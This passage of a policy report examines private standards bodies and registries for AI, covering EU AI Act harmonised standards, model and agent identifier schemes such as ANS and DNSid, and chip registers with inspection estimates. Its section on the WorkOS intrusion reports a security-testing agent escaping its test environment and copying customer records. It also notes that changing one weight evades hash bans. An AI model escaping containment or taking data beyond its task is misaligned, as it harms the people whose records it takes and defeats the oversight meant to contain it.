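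2. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard that explains how to meet the requirement.
3. A joint committee of experts writes a draft, and the national standards bodies comment and vote on it.
4. The Commission checks the text and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. It is then a harmonised standard.
5. Authorities presume that a system which conforms to the standard also meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

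A company can prove compliance without following the standard, but that takes more work and carries more risk. The presumption matters especially for hiring tools, which the Act generally treats as high-risk. Their providers can assess their own products without an outside inspector, so for most of them the standard would be the main guide to what the law requires.

The words "judged to be acceptable" don't specify who makes the judgement or what number to use. If CEN and CENELEC supplied a number, a private committee would in effect set the limit for the whole EU. Otherwise, each company will set its own limit and defend it if an authority asks.

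### The missed deadlines

In May 2023, the Commission asked for the standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. In October 2025, they adopted emergency measures that let small groups of experts finish late drafts and allowed publication after one vote instead of two. These measures traded legitimacy for speed, which Mueller and Yoo warn about.

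The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286:2026, appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management for companies that provide high-risk systems (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*). The rest were still in development that month. A management standard probably came first because a committee can agree on how a company should organise its checks without agreeing on how many errors are too many.

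By then the EU had changed the law to allow for the delay in standards. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval of the changes in late June. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI inside regulated products such as machinery will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. According to European Parliament Research, the amending law gives the missing standards as one reason for the postponement.

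The EU's experience weakens the claim that private bodies are faster. The EU took a little over three years to get from a proposal to a published AI Act, and CEN and CENELEC took slightly longer to produce one harmonised standard after the Commission's request. Mueller and Yoo could fairly reply that this isn't the system they recommend. The committee also has a good defence, because it had to turn a law's broad words into something testable, and for the first year the law itself was still changing. But any private body that writes standards for a regulator will face the same difficulty.

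The delay also gave the committee unintended power. Its members had no vote in Parliament, but their lateness helped postpone legal protections for job applicants and others by more than a year. A legislature that relies on a private body should therefore prepare a substitute. The AI Act provides one by letting the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards don't arrive or aren't good enough, but the EU chose to postpone the protections instead.

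As of October 2026, the Commission hadn't requested standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. It points developers to a code of practice that independent experts drafted at its invitation. Following the code helps a developer show compliance but doesn't bring the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. Under the code, each developer defines its own levels for the most severe risks and justifies which ones it will accept. The EU therefore hasn't set a common limit for the most powerful models or asked a private standards body to set one.

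### Who writes the European standards

In a January 2025 report, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that of the 143 joint committee members it counted, 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. The group is hostile to large technology companies, and a head count doesn't show who wrote which clause. But the proportions are plausible, because the work takes years and the experts' employers usually pay for it.

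National standards bodies, rather than companies, control the final vote. This protects against the kind of packed meeting that defeated plastic conduit in the United States. It offers little protection during drafting, when a well-prepared expert can shape a clause long before the vote.

A small group can be overruled even when a body decides by consensus. ISO and its electrical counterpart define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from any "important part" of the interests concerned. Mueller and Yoo consider a case where civil society makes up 15% of a body and mostly objects to a proposal. The others could still declare consensus if they had listened and tried to resolve the disagreement. To prevent this, the body could require consensus within each group. On the European committee, that would give the 9% a veto. Such a veto would be reasonable for a standard on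 bias, but it would make the committee even slower.

On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how EU AI standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission has also proposed replacing the EU's main law on standards, but Parliament and the Council still have to agree. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists new transparency and inclusivity requirements among the changes. Adach writes for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology and welcomes the proposal.

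### What the EU's courts have decided

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder used crushed stone under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building, and repairs cost about €1.55 million. A harmonised standard covered the stone, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the EU's Court of Justice could interpret that standard. The Court of Justice decided that it could, because the standard was part of EU law. A private body had written the text, but the Commission had requested it, supervised the work and published a reference to it, and EU law gave it legal effects.

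Charging people to read a standard is harder to justify when the standard is part of the law. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the publishers' copyright. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice ruled against the Commission because people need to be able to find out what the law requires of them and others. The Court didn't decide whether the standards were protected by copyright.

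The ruling threatens an important source of income for ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). As Fort points out, both keep most of their standards behind a paywall and rely on the royalties. Many European standards reuse their text, and in late 2024 they took the European Commission to the EU's General Court over its release of such documents. A founder who expects a standard to gain legal effect therefore needs a way to fund the work without selling the document.

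A Dutch case about cigarettes is a warning about measurement methods. EU law limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that a cigarette may emit, and requires manufacturers to measure them with ISO methods that the tobacco industry was heavily involved in developing. The test machine leaves the tiny holes in the filter open, but smokers partly cover them with their fingers and lips. When the Dutch public health institute covered the holes, nearly all the brands it tested exceeded the limits.

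A foundation against youth smoking challenged the ISO measurement method, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that it remained binding on manufacturers. Nobody could enforce the ISO documents against the general public, however, because they weren't published in the Official Journal. The legislature set the limits, but how much they protected anyone depended on a private body's measurement method. The same could happen with a legal limit on a hiring tool's errors if the industry chose the test data.

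### One country, one vote at ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC have run a joint committee on AI since 2017, and it has published dozens of standards. Each participating country has one vote. A draft international standard normally passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it.

Voting by country prevents a company from buying a seat of its own, as it can at the Agentic AI Foundation. But a national standards body casts each country's vote, and that body may not be part of the government. In the United States, it is a private non-profit. Large companies can also have employees on several national delegations.

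Fort rates a worldwide forum of this kind high on legitimacy but low on responsiveness. ISO and IEC wait for their members to propose new work and typically revise a standard every five years. A definition of "training data" can go that long without revision, but a test of the newest models' abilities probably can't.

Countries may also want the same standard to serve different purposes. The European Commission's researchers found that international standards on AI risk mostly dealt with risks to an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights, so the EU couldn't simply adopt them. Even when countries vote on a standard and most accept it, each government still has to check whether it protects the people its own law is meant to protect.

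### A verdict for each kind of standard

| Kind of standard | What a private body should do | What a public authority should do |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Decide alone | Step in if companies use the format to shut out rivals |
| Measurement method | Write it and keep it up to date | Choose what to measure when the law depends on the result, and replace a method that misleads |
| Risk limit | Describe the options and their likely effects | Set the limit |

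An open body such as the IETF or W3C is a good choice for formats, and there is little reason to found a new one. Measurement needs a private body's expertise, but it also needs people who don't work for the companies being tested and who can block a method that works only in theory. The body should publish its test results so that outsiders can reproduce them.

A private body can reasonably set a risk limit when the people who bear the risk agree to it. A group of banks could decide together how many false alarms they will tolerate from a tool that guards their own computers, but job applicants haven't agreed to the error rate of a tool that screens them.

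A private body can still do most of the work on a legal limit by leaving a blank in its standard. For the hiring tool, the clause might read:

> The share of qualified applicants rejected, measured as in clause 5, shall not exceed the value set by the competent public authority for this use. If the authority has set no value, the provider shall publish the value it has chosen and its reasons.

The committee would write clause 5 and estimate what limits of 5%, 10% and 15% would mean for applicants and employers. The authority would choose one of these limits after hearing from both groups, and could later change it without reopening the whole standard. The committee could improve the method while the limit stayed the same, provided it told the authority whenever a new method would change the results.

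AI has hundreds of uses, and an authority with a small staff might leave the limits for nearly all of them blank. Companies would then set their own limits, as they largely do now, but they would have to do so in public. The authority should start with uses where a mistake deprives someone of a job, a home or medical care and that person had no say in whether the tool was used.

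## Judging a private registry for model and agent identifiers

A limit on a hiring tool's errors is hard to enforce if nobody can establish which version of the tool an employer used. An identifier would help, but people who ask for one may have any of four things in mind:

| What gets the identifier | Example | When the identifier should change | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file of weights | The download of an open model | Whenever the file changes at all | Anyone with the file |
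| A family of models | Every size and version sold under one name | When the developer decides that a model is new | Mostly the developer |
| A hosted service | A chatbot that people reach through a website | Unclear, since the provider can swap the model or its instructions | Mostly the provider |
| A running agent | A program that is booking a flight this afternoon | With each run, or hardly ever, depending on the purpose | Whoever runs it |

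A laboratory that finds a dangerous ability in an open model wants to name the exact file. A rejected job applicant needs to identify the hosted service as it was on the day of the decision. A shop that receives an order from an agent mainly wants to know who will pay if the agent made a mistake. A registry that served all three would need several kinds of entry, with different rules for keeping them current.

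### Identifying a file by its hash

A weights file can have a unique identifier without an authority to assign one, because a program can calculate a short code, called a hash, from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters that begin with 2cf24dba. For "Hello", they begin with 185f8db3. Anyone with the same file gets the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that produces the same code.

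Suppose a developer releases a model with 7 billion weights and stores each one in 16 bits, which makes a file of about 14 gigabytes. Other people then work on it:

| What someone does | New hash? | How the result behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the file | No | Identically |
| Saves the same weights in another file format | Yes | Identically |
| Compresses each weight to 4 bits (about 3.5 gigabytes) | Yes | Usually much like the original |
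| Fine-tunes the model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests | Yes | Very differently on those requests |
| Changes one weight slightly | Yes | Almost identically |

Matching hashes show that two files are the same, but a mismatch doesn't show how much they differ. If cloud companies refused to host files on a list of banned hashes, a user could evade the ban by changing one weight. A small add-on file loaded with the original can also change how a model behaves without changing the original's hash.

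To record that the compressed and fine-tuned files descend from the first one, a registry needs a declaration from whoever made them and some way to check it. *AI Identification* (2026) proposes a scheme for following a model through such changes:

1. The developer hashes the model's weights to get an identifier for machines, and adds a readable one for people.
2. The developer records the identifiers on a blockchain, where nobody can quietly alter them.
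3. At set checkpoints, the operator uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, to show that it holds the registered weights without revealing them.
4. After fine-tuning or pruning (removing less important weights), the operator calculates a new hash. If the change is large enough, the operator has to register again or face a review.

To measure the change, the scheme compares the distinct sequences of bytes in the two files:

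distance = 1 − (sequences in both files ÷ sequences in either file).

If the files contain 1,000 distinct sequences between them and share 900, the distance is 0.1. *AI Identification* sensibly presents this distance only as a screening signal. It would be weak evidence of lineage, because compressing every weight to 4 bits rewrites most of the file and would produce a large distance even if the model behaved much as before.

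The proofs would be most useful for hosted services, whose customers can't hash a file they never see. But a proof at a checkpoint shows only that the company has the registered model, and the company could serve customers a different one an hour later. The scheme is a concept without measurements, so it is unclear how much computation it would need for a very large model. A blockchain also can't detect a developer's lie about a model's parent, so someone still has to investigate and settle disputes.

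### McKernon and colleagues' national registries

For the most capable models, McKernon and colleagues want much more than a name and a hash. In their example, a developer would have to register any model that meets one of these conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations
- the training data contained at least 10¹⁴ tokens (short pieces of text or other data)
- at least 10¹² parameters are active while the model runs
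- training took at least 10²³ operations, and the model either trained mainly on data about a high-risk area or has shown that it makes harm there easier. The areas include biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that copy themselves.

The developer would register the model before giving the public access to it. The entry would name the legal entity responsible and describe the model's size, computing power, training data, architecture, hardware, security, test results and uses. It would also state which parts of the model are open and how the developer monitors it after release. The developer would confirm or correct the entry twice a year.

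To limit paperwork, related models could share a family entry based on the most capable version. Under the proposed 20% margin, a new version would need a full entry only if it took over 20% more computation to train than the registered version. If the registered version took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a developer would just report the name of a new version that took 2.2 × 10²⁶, which is 10% more. A version that took 2.5 × 10²⁶, or 25% more, would need a full entry.

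The margin works badly for fine-tuning, which normally uses a small fraction of the original computing power. A developer could remove a model's safety training and stay far below 20%. McKernon and colleagues would also require a full entry after a large jump in a dangerous ability, but they acknowledged in 2024 that there were no reliable tests for such jumps.

Businesses would have to check that the models they use are in the registry, much as banks have to check their customers. That requires a public list with a unique identifier for each model, although most other information would stay confidential.

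McKernon and colleagues give two main reasons for having the government run the registry. Outsourcing can create conflicts of interest, and they cite the failures in Boeing's certification work and the credit ratings that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. They also want officials to learn about AI by running the registry, and to work closely with the people who write AI policy.

The first reason is strong for confidential information, since few developers would want to describe their security to a body whose board included competitors. It is much weaker for the public list, because giving a model a number involves little judgement. The second reason is compatible with a private list, since officials could learn a lot from the confidential files without assigning the numbers themselves. But the government must keep control of the thresholds. McKernon and colleagues expect repeated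 revisions as training becomes more efficient, and each revision would decide which companies must report.

### Registers that exist in law

McKernon and colleagues surveyed existing registers in 2024 and found several with much narrower purposes. New York City listed algorithmic tools that its own agencies used. China required providers of certain algorithms, including ones that generate content, to file basic details and a self-assessment within ten days of publication. The US government required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order behind that rule in January 2025.

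The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems. It covers systems according to their use, so two hiring tools built on the same model would have separate entries. The EU has postponed the rules for such uses until December 2027, so the database may stay fairly empty until then.

In February 2026, *AI Identification* still named the EU and China as the main examples of compulsory registration, and compared both to conventional collections of descriptive data. An official can use a register like that to find out whom to call, but not to verify that the model running today is the one the provider described.

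### An identifier for AI scientists

Vidal and Monperrus propose a register for a smaller group, AI systems that write scientific papers. They cite Project Rachel, in which an automated identity published more than a dozen papers and a journal invited it to review a paper. Their AICID would give each system a permanent number and a public record of its name, underlying model, version, creation date and human operator.

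The registry would be modeled on ORCID, a non-profit that has issued over 25 million identifiers to researchers. An operator would have to log in with an ORCID identifier to register an AI. Publishers and universities would pay annual membership fees, and anyone could search the records for free.

The operator decides when an AI counts as new. One operator might register again whenever the underlying model changes, while another might keep the old number. This avoids an argument that nobody could settle, but it also lets an operator abandon a number linked to several retractions. Readers could still find the operator's other AIs if the operator's own identity is real. But ORCID may require only a confirmed email address, and Vidal and Monperrus report that AI identities have obtained identifiers from systems meant for humans.

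Vidal and Monperrus suggest that a journal could use AICID to reject papers by AI systems automatically. If many journals did so, honest operators would have a reason not to register, and dishonest ones would submit under a human name. AICID would work better at journals that accept some papers by AI systems and punish operators who conceal AI authorship.

Despite these weaknesses, a non-profit is a good choice here because publishers need the information, can require authors to supply it, and have a reason to pay for it. Using a non-profit also means that no government has to decide which AI systems count as scientists.

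### How Agent Name Service works

Private bodies for agent identifiers are already forming. The furthest along is Agent Name Service (ANS), which began at GoDaddy, a large seller of domain names. The Linux Foundation launched it as a project on 10 November 2026, with a technical steering committee to govern the specification. According to CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name*, ANS's backers include Cisco, Cloudflare, DigiCert and Salesforce.

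Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, described the process in an April draft. For a travel company that owns example.com, it would go roughly like this:

1. The company picks a name that contains a version number and a domain, such as ans://v1.0.0.booking.example.com.
2. It sends the name to a registration authority, with at least one address where others can reach the agent.
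3. The authority checks that the company controls the domain, for example by asking it to place a code in the domain's DNS records.
4. The authority arranges two certificates. One is an ordinary web certificate for the domain, and the other comes from a private issuer and covers this version of the agent.
5. The authority adds the registration to a log that allows new entries but no deletions.
6. The company publishes DNS records that point to the log entry.

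Another agent can then choose among three levels of checking. At the lowest level, "Bronze", it checks only the web certificate. "Silver" adds a comparison with a fingerprint in the DNS, and "Gold" adds a check of the log. Every change to the agent's software, including a return to old code, requires a new version number and a new registration.

Courtney and colleagues illustrate the need for ANS with an agent paying a supplier $50,000. A fraudster has registered a domain that resembles the supplier's and obtained a valid web certificate for it. But the fraudster could also register a fake agent with ANS, because the basic check covers only control of the domain. To be safe, the payer would have to know the supplier's real domain or insist on an optional extra that ties the agent to a company, such as a Legal Entity Identifier.

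They also describe a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly changes its model. ANS would require the supplier to register the change, but the basic protocol can't confirm that the running code is the registered version. Courtney and colleagues leave that to future work. The log is therefore a good record of what a supplier declared and when, which could be valuable evidence in a later dispute.

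Any organisation may run a registration authority, so ANS doesn't need a single registry. But web browsers don't recognise the private issuers, and the browser makers' limits on certificate lifetimes don't apply to them. In the planned federation, an agent's software would download a list of the registration authorities that comply with the rules. That list would be quite like a root, because whoever kept it could exclude an authority and, with it, all the agents it had registered.

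The April draft left fees, name allocation, dispute settlement and control of root certificates to a later paper. It also allowed the same organisation to run both an authority and its log, which would make forgery easier. Courtney and colleagues suggest regularly publishing a fingerprint of the log on an independent ledger, so that an operator couldn't rewrite old entries unnoticed. The software was also immature. According to CircleID, a June review by the Cloud Security Alliance found that the sample implementation used mock cryptography for demonstration.

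### DNSid and the other drafts

DNSid has the narrower purpose of establishing who answers for an agent, including after the agent has stopped running. *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)* (Ihsanullah, 2026) gives the example of an agent that signs a financial report and then shuts down. Months later, an auditor needs to know who was responsible and which cryptographic key was valid at the time.

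The owner publishes one signed DNS record under the agent's domain name. It names the owner's domain and points to the owner's keys, the agent's keys, a status page and a log. To start the log, the owner and the agent each sign an entry with their own key, so an owner can't claim somebody else's agent. Later entries record events such as a change of key or the agent's retirement.

| | ANS | DNSid |
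|---|---|---|
| Who makes the entry | A registration authority, after checking the domain | The owner |
| What it covers | One version of an agent | An agent, whatever version it runs |
| After a software update | The owner registers again | The owner does nothing unless the keys or other details change |
| History | A log, public for agents on the open internet | A log, which the owner may keep private |
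| Finding agents | Outside services can build indexes from the log | Other systems have to do this |

A company could use both DNSid and ANS, since they put their records in different places in the DNS. DNSid is nearly enough for a shop that wants to know whom to bill. The version numbers in ANS are more useful to a bank that has approved a particular release, if the bank can also inspect the supplier's systems.

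There are other contenders. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* describes about half a dozen proposals, including one from Verisign for two new types of DNS record that would help people find agents. *DNS-Anchored Identity Discovery for Autonomous Agents* (Noss and Jeftovic, 2026) proposes that operators themselves would publish an agent's public key in the DNS, and the agent would sign each request.

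These are drafts, which anyone may submit, and none is an IETF standard. In July the IETF held a session in Vienna to find out whether enough people would work on finding and naming agents. The session had not led to a working group when Domain Brief published its article.

According to Flanagan, a joint session of two groups that work on software identity and permissions at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco discussed the difference between a program and one running copy of it. An agent may also create a subagent to do part of a job, and it isn't obvious what a hotel needs to know about the subagent. An ANS name covers a version, so the name alone can't show which of a thousand running copies made a booking.

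Flanagan also points out that knowing which software made a request does little to establish whether it has permission. The hotel may only need proof that the agent can spend up to $300, and that proof doesn't have to include the traveller's name.

### The WorkOS intrusion

In October 2026 an unknown program took customer records from an internal sales tool at WorkOS, a company that sells login software. The program first got in on 25 October and copied records in bulk on 30 October, when an employee noticed unusual activity. WorkOS couldn't tell who was responsible. After the company published a notice on 2 November, a security researcher came forward.

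According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the researcher had been running tests with ARTEX, an AI tool for finding security weaknesses, when the agent escaped from its test environment. An outside forensics firm confirmed that the researcher's evidence matched the company's logs. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) notes that the account of an accidental escape comes from the researcher, and that how the agent escaped remains unexplained.

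CircleID uses the case to explain why agents need identifiers, because the agent entered another company's systems with nothing to show who was responsible for it. A working identifier could have saved WorkOS several days of uncertainty. But a test agent never meant to reach the internet might well have had no registered identifier, and nothing would have forced it to present one.

WorkOS could have required callers to identify themselves, but it didn't even require a proper password. Anyone on the internet could reach its tool, which accepted a predictable credential meant for software development and didn't limit the rate of requests. WorkOS itself concluded that better controls would have reduced or prevented the damage.

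Criminals and spies are less likely than careless researchers to register an agent under their own names. Bot Mutiny reports that a China-linked group has also used ARTEX in intrusions. The incident is therefore a better reason to treat unidentified agents with suspicion than to expect a registry to trace them. A service could let agents with a known owner make more requests and hold all other agents to a low limit.

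### Who would sell the names

CircleID's *OpenAI, Meta and Registry Operators Seek New gTLDs* counted 13 applicants for the domain ending .agent when ICANN published the applications on 7 October 2026. They include OpenAI, Meta and Google's registry company. OpenAI has also applied for .model. ICANN still has to evaluate the applications.

The winner would set the wholesale price of .agent names and could have considerable say over who may register one. If OpenAI won, its competitors might hesitate to put their agents under .agent. But ANS and DNSid work under any domain ending, so the winner would control agent identity only if shops and banks began to distrust agents with other endings. A founder can help prevent this by refusing to give any ending special treatment.

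Domain companies stand to gain from AI agents even if .agent never becomes important. At a 2026 meeting of domain registries and registrars, Bladel (2026), in *ANS*, compared an estimate of more than a billion agents by 2030 with about 350 million registered domain names. If one in ten of a billion agents had its own domain, at an illustrative price of $10 a year, those domains would bring in $1 billion a year.

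The design determines how much of that money anyone must spend. Under ANS, a company can name all its agents under a domain it already owns. DNSid allows this too, but Ihsanullah writes that accountability and privacy are strongest when each agent has its own registered domain. He wrote the draft at Identity Digital, which says it operates more than 34 million domains. In September, Identity Digital spun off the DNSid work as a company called Known.

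Separate domains have a technical advantage, because an owner can transfer or shut down one without affecting the others. But most companies could manage with one, and a standard shouldn't push them to buy more.

Known has attracted respected supporters. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, was joining the project. CircleID's *Known Expands Advisory Council to Advance DNS-Based AI Agent Identity* announced four more advisers. They may improve the design, but advisers can't replace rules on who controls the project.

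Bladel, of GoDaddy, also warned in his slides that two or three companies might otherwise build closed systems with app-store fees and opaque rules. Sine, a GoDaddy executive, argued in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* (2026) that the internet already has the blueprint. GoDaddy would profit from a system based on domain names, but their argument is still good because many firms sell domain names and customers can move a name from one seller to another.

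### Privacy and conduct

Flanagan worries that giving agents identifiers will expose the people who use them. Someone might have an agent look for a new job, manage a medical condition or get around a website that their disability makes hard to use. If the agent has the same identifier everywhere, companies can combine records of its activities into a detailed picture of that person's life. A permanent public log could make this easier.

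DNSid only partly solves the problem of identifying the person behind an agent. An owner may give an agent a meaningless name, and finding the person behind it may require help from a domain registrar or a court. That seems reasonable for a small purchase, but a supplier about to ship $50,000 worth of goods will want to know the buyer's legal name first.

Under DNSid, a platform that runs agents for many users is the accountable party, and its internal records show which user gave each instruction. This is probably the best arrangement for personal agents. A shop would see only that a known platform is accountable for the order, although users would have to trust the platform with their records.

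A registered name proves very little about its owner's conduct. Someone can control a domain, pass every technical check and still defraud customers. Courtney and colleagues accept this and leave judgements about conduct to outside auditors and to services that would score agents on matters such as disputed transactions. Ihsanullah rules out judging whether an owner is trustworthy.

Names let agents build a history. If customers report fraud by one agent, other shops can look out for its domain. But the fraudster can buy another domain for a few dollars, so shops would have to be cautious about names with a short history, which is hard on honest new businesses. A link to a verified company would help both shops and new businesses, because a new agent could then draw on its owner's reputation.

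The registration authorities shouldn't sell these scores. An authority that did would be tempted to favour its own customers, and owners might feel they had to register with it to get a good rating.

### The verdict for models

A private body should keep the public list of model identifiers, and a government should decide who has to be on it. Developers who release open models have good reason to want a stable public name, because researchers and customers need to refer to the same version. The draft mandate for a model registry would suit this work with two additional fields:

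- **Hashes:** the hash of each weights file that the developer has released.
- **Parent model:** the model from which this one descends, marked "declared", "confirmed by the parent's developer" or "disputed".

The parent field would be incomplete, since people who strip the safety training from a model may not want to disclose it. Someone who finds a flaw in a popular model could still use the field to warn the developers of its declared descendants.

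The government should set the thresholds for compulsory registration and keep the confidential information in its own files, under the same public identifiers. It would know about models whose developers would never volunteer the details, and the private body would have no secrets to protect. If the government does nothing, the private registry will still be useful to researchers and buyers, but it won't give the early warning that McKernon and colleagues want.

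### The verdict for agents

Private bodies should run the identity system for agents, but they don't need a single registry. The DNS already supplies unique, readable names, and several registration authorities can check them. The authorities need to share a record format and a fair way to decide which authorities others should trust.

A record as small as DNSid's is the best starting point. Businesses that care about versions can add ANS registration. Whoever keeps the list of trusted authorities should admit any organisation that passes a published test and require a different organisation to run each authority's log. Because the Linux Foundation often lets companies pay for board seats, the founders should also ensure that no group of large AI or domain companies can control admission to the list.

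Governments should decide when an agent's owner must be a verified legal entity, for example before the agent can move large sums of money. They should also decide who may identify the person behind an anonymous name, and on what evidence.

ANS has more support than its rivals, but as of November 2026 it had only just become a formal project. Before a bank relies on it, the steering committee should be able to explain what would happen if a thief took over a company's domain during a weekend and registered a new payment agent. Under the April draft, an authority must revoke the existing registration when it detects that control of a domain has changed. That would cut off the real company's agent and leave the thief's in place, so the company would need to reach someone that weekend who could reverse the change.

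## Judging a private registry of AI chips and computing power

A chip register is easier to keep accurate than a model register. Unlike a model or an agent, a chip can't be copied and is in only one place at a time, and the few companies that design the best chips already number them. But this advantage depends on the owners cooperating, and those whom governments most want to find have the strongest reasons to hide.

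### Why chips suit a register

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which has 19 authors, makes the broadest case for governing AI through its hardware. LCFI, a Cambridge research centre that helped lead the work, summarises the reasons: large amounts of computing power can be detected, counted and withheld from buyers, and they come from very few suppliers.

Chips for AI data centres are also a tiny part of the chip industry. LCFI reports an estimate that in 2022 they made up less than 1% of advanced chips and less than 1 in 400,000 of all chips. A register could therefore ignore the chips in phones, cars and games consoles.

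Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, counted fewer than two dozen factories in the world that could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training. Sales are even more concentrated. Convergence Analysis, a research group writing before the 2024 US election, put the combined market share of Nvidia and AMD above 95%. A register should begin at the factory, because most other designers of AI chips keep their chips and rent out access, and a register that began with the first sale would miss them.

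### From the factory to the scrapyard

An international non-profit that kept the register would have to follow each chip through six steps:

1. **Scope.** The register covers chips that could do a significant part of the work of training a dangerous model. Someone has to revise the definition regularly, because designers can make a chip that falls just below any fixed limit.
2. **Identifier.** The manufacturer gives each chip a number and, ideally, a secret cryptographic key inside the chip. An inspector can send the chip a random message and check its signature, which is much harder to fake than a printed number.
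3. **First owner.** The manufacturer reports the chip and its buyer. The register's staff check that the buyer exists and who controls it, perhaps using its Legal Entity Identifier.
4. **Transfers.** The seller and the buyer both confirm each sale within about a week. If only the seller had to report, it could name a buyer who had never heard of the chip.
5. **Checks.** Inspectors pick chips at random and ask their owners to produce them.
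6. **Scrapping.** The owner reports chips that it has destroyed or lost. One burnt-out chip needs little attention, but a claim that 2,000 chips went into a shredder needs a witness.

The fourth step is probably the weakest. A manufacturer sells thousands of chips at a time and keeps good records, but a chip may later pass through several resellers in different countries. Shavit would make the last recorded holder responsible for any chip that goes missing. This gives an honest reseller a good reason to report a sale, but a shell company can avoid responsibility by closing.

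A deposit would help a little. The manufacturer of a $40,000 chip, for example, could deposit $2,000, and whoever owned the chip could collect $400 a year for five years by confirming where it was. If a payment went unclaimed, the register's staff would know to check on that chip. But losing $2,000 won't deter a smuggler who can resell the chip for an extra $10,000.

### Three designs for a register

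The three main proposals have different purposes, which explains most of the differences between them.

| | Shavit | *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | Convergence Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Catch training runs that break agreed rules | Show governments who has how much computing power | Enforce US export controls and prepare for later rules |
| **Who is in charge** | A group of governments | Governments cooperating internationally | The US Commerce Department |
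| **Who reports** | Factories, then every later holder | Producers, sellers and resellers | US manufacturers, then owners |
| **Main weakness** | Part of the method doesn't exist yet | A black market in unrecorded chips | Resales between foreign companies |

Shavit's directory of chip owners is part of a larger system. At random moments, each chip would save traces of the model it was training, and inspectors would compare them with the developer's records. The directory was the more practical part because nobody had a reliable way to detect faked records when Shavit wrote.

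*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that governments require reports of every chip transfer. It considers secret production of "ghost chips" near the state of the art unlikely because advanced factories are so hard to build. Bennett School's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a summary of the same work, nevertheless warns of a black market in untraceable chips. Both can be right, because someone could remove chips from the records after a known factory makes them.

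Convergence Analysis thought that a president could order a US register of AI chips without Congress, but that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, lacked the money to run it. Tracking chips abroad would be even harder. If a Singaporean company sold chips to a Brazilian one, the United States could demand a report only by threatening to cut both companies off from American technology, and Convergence Analysis expected allies to object.

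None of the three relies on a private body to make owners report. An essay in Asterisk says an industry association or an independent watchdog could keep the registry, but that a government agency is the most plausible choice.

### What random checks can find

Inspectors don't need to see every chip. If 1% of the recorded chips are missing, each random check has a 99% chance of finding its chip in place. The chance that n checks all miss the problem is 0.99ⁿ, and for that to fall to 5%,

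n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

If 1% of the chips are missing, 299 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The number of checks needed is practically the same for a register of 100,000 chips or 10 million. Shavit assumes that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so 299 checks would take one person less than four months. If only 0.1% were missing, it would take 2,995 checks to have the same chance.

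This is cheap, but it only tests the register as a whole. Inspectors would have to check about 260 chips to clear one company with 1,000 chips to the same standard. Inspectors would also have to arrive with little warning. Rehman criticises the proposed US Chip Security Act because it mentions "periodic" inspections, which an owner could prepare for, and doesn't require random ones.

Shavit asks a harder question, which is whether any chip took part in a forbidden training run. Imagine a limit of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, ten million chips worldwide, and a developer that trains a model with twice the permitted amount:

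- The part of the run above the limit would need about 49,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023, working flat out for 30 days. That is 0.49% of all chips.
- About 95% of those would have saved at least one trace in that time, so a random check has a 0.47% chance of finding evidence.
- A 90% chance of catching the run therefore takes about 490 checks a month, or 6,000 a year.

Smaller training runs use fewer chips and are harder to find. For a limit of 10²⁵ operations and chips three times as fast, Shavit estimates that 232,000 checks a year would be needed. That would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

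### What an unrecorded 1% could do

All these checks start from the register, so they can't find a chip that nobody entered. Suppose factories make a million H100s and 1% never reach the register. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might get 40% of that in practice. In 90 days the missing 10,000 chips could perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

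*Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) explains that the EU's AI Act imposes stricter duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and that President Biden's order on AI, since revoked, set its threshold at 10²⁶. California also adopted 10²⁶ in a 2025 law. The unrecorded chips could train a model using three times the EU's threshold, or about a third of the American one.

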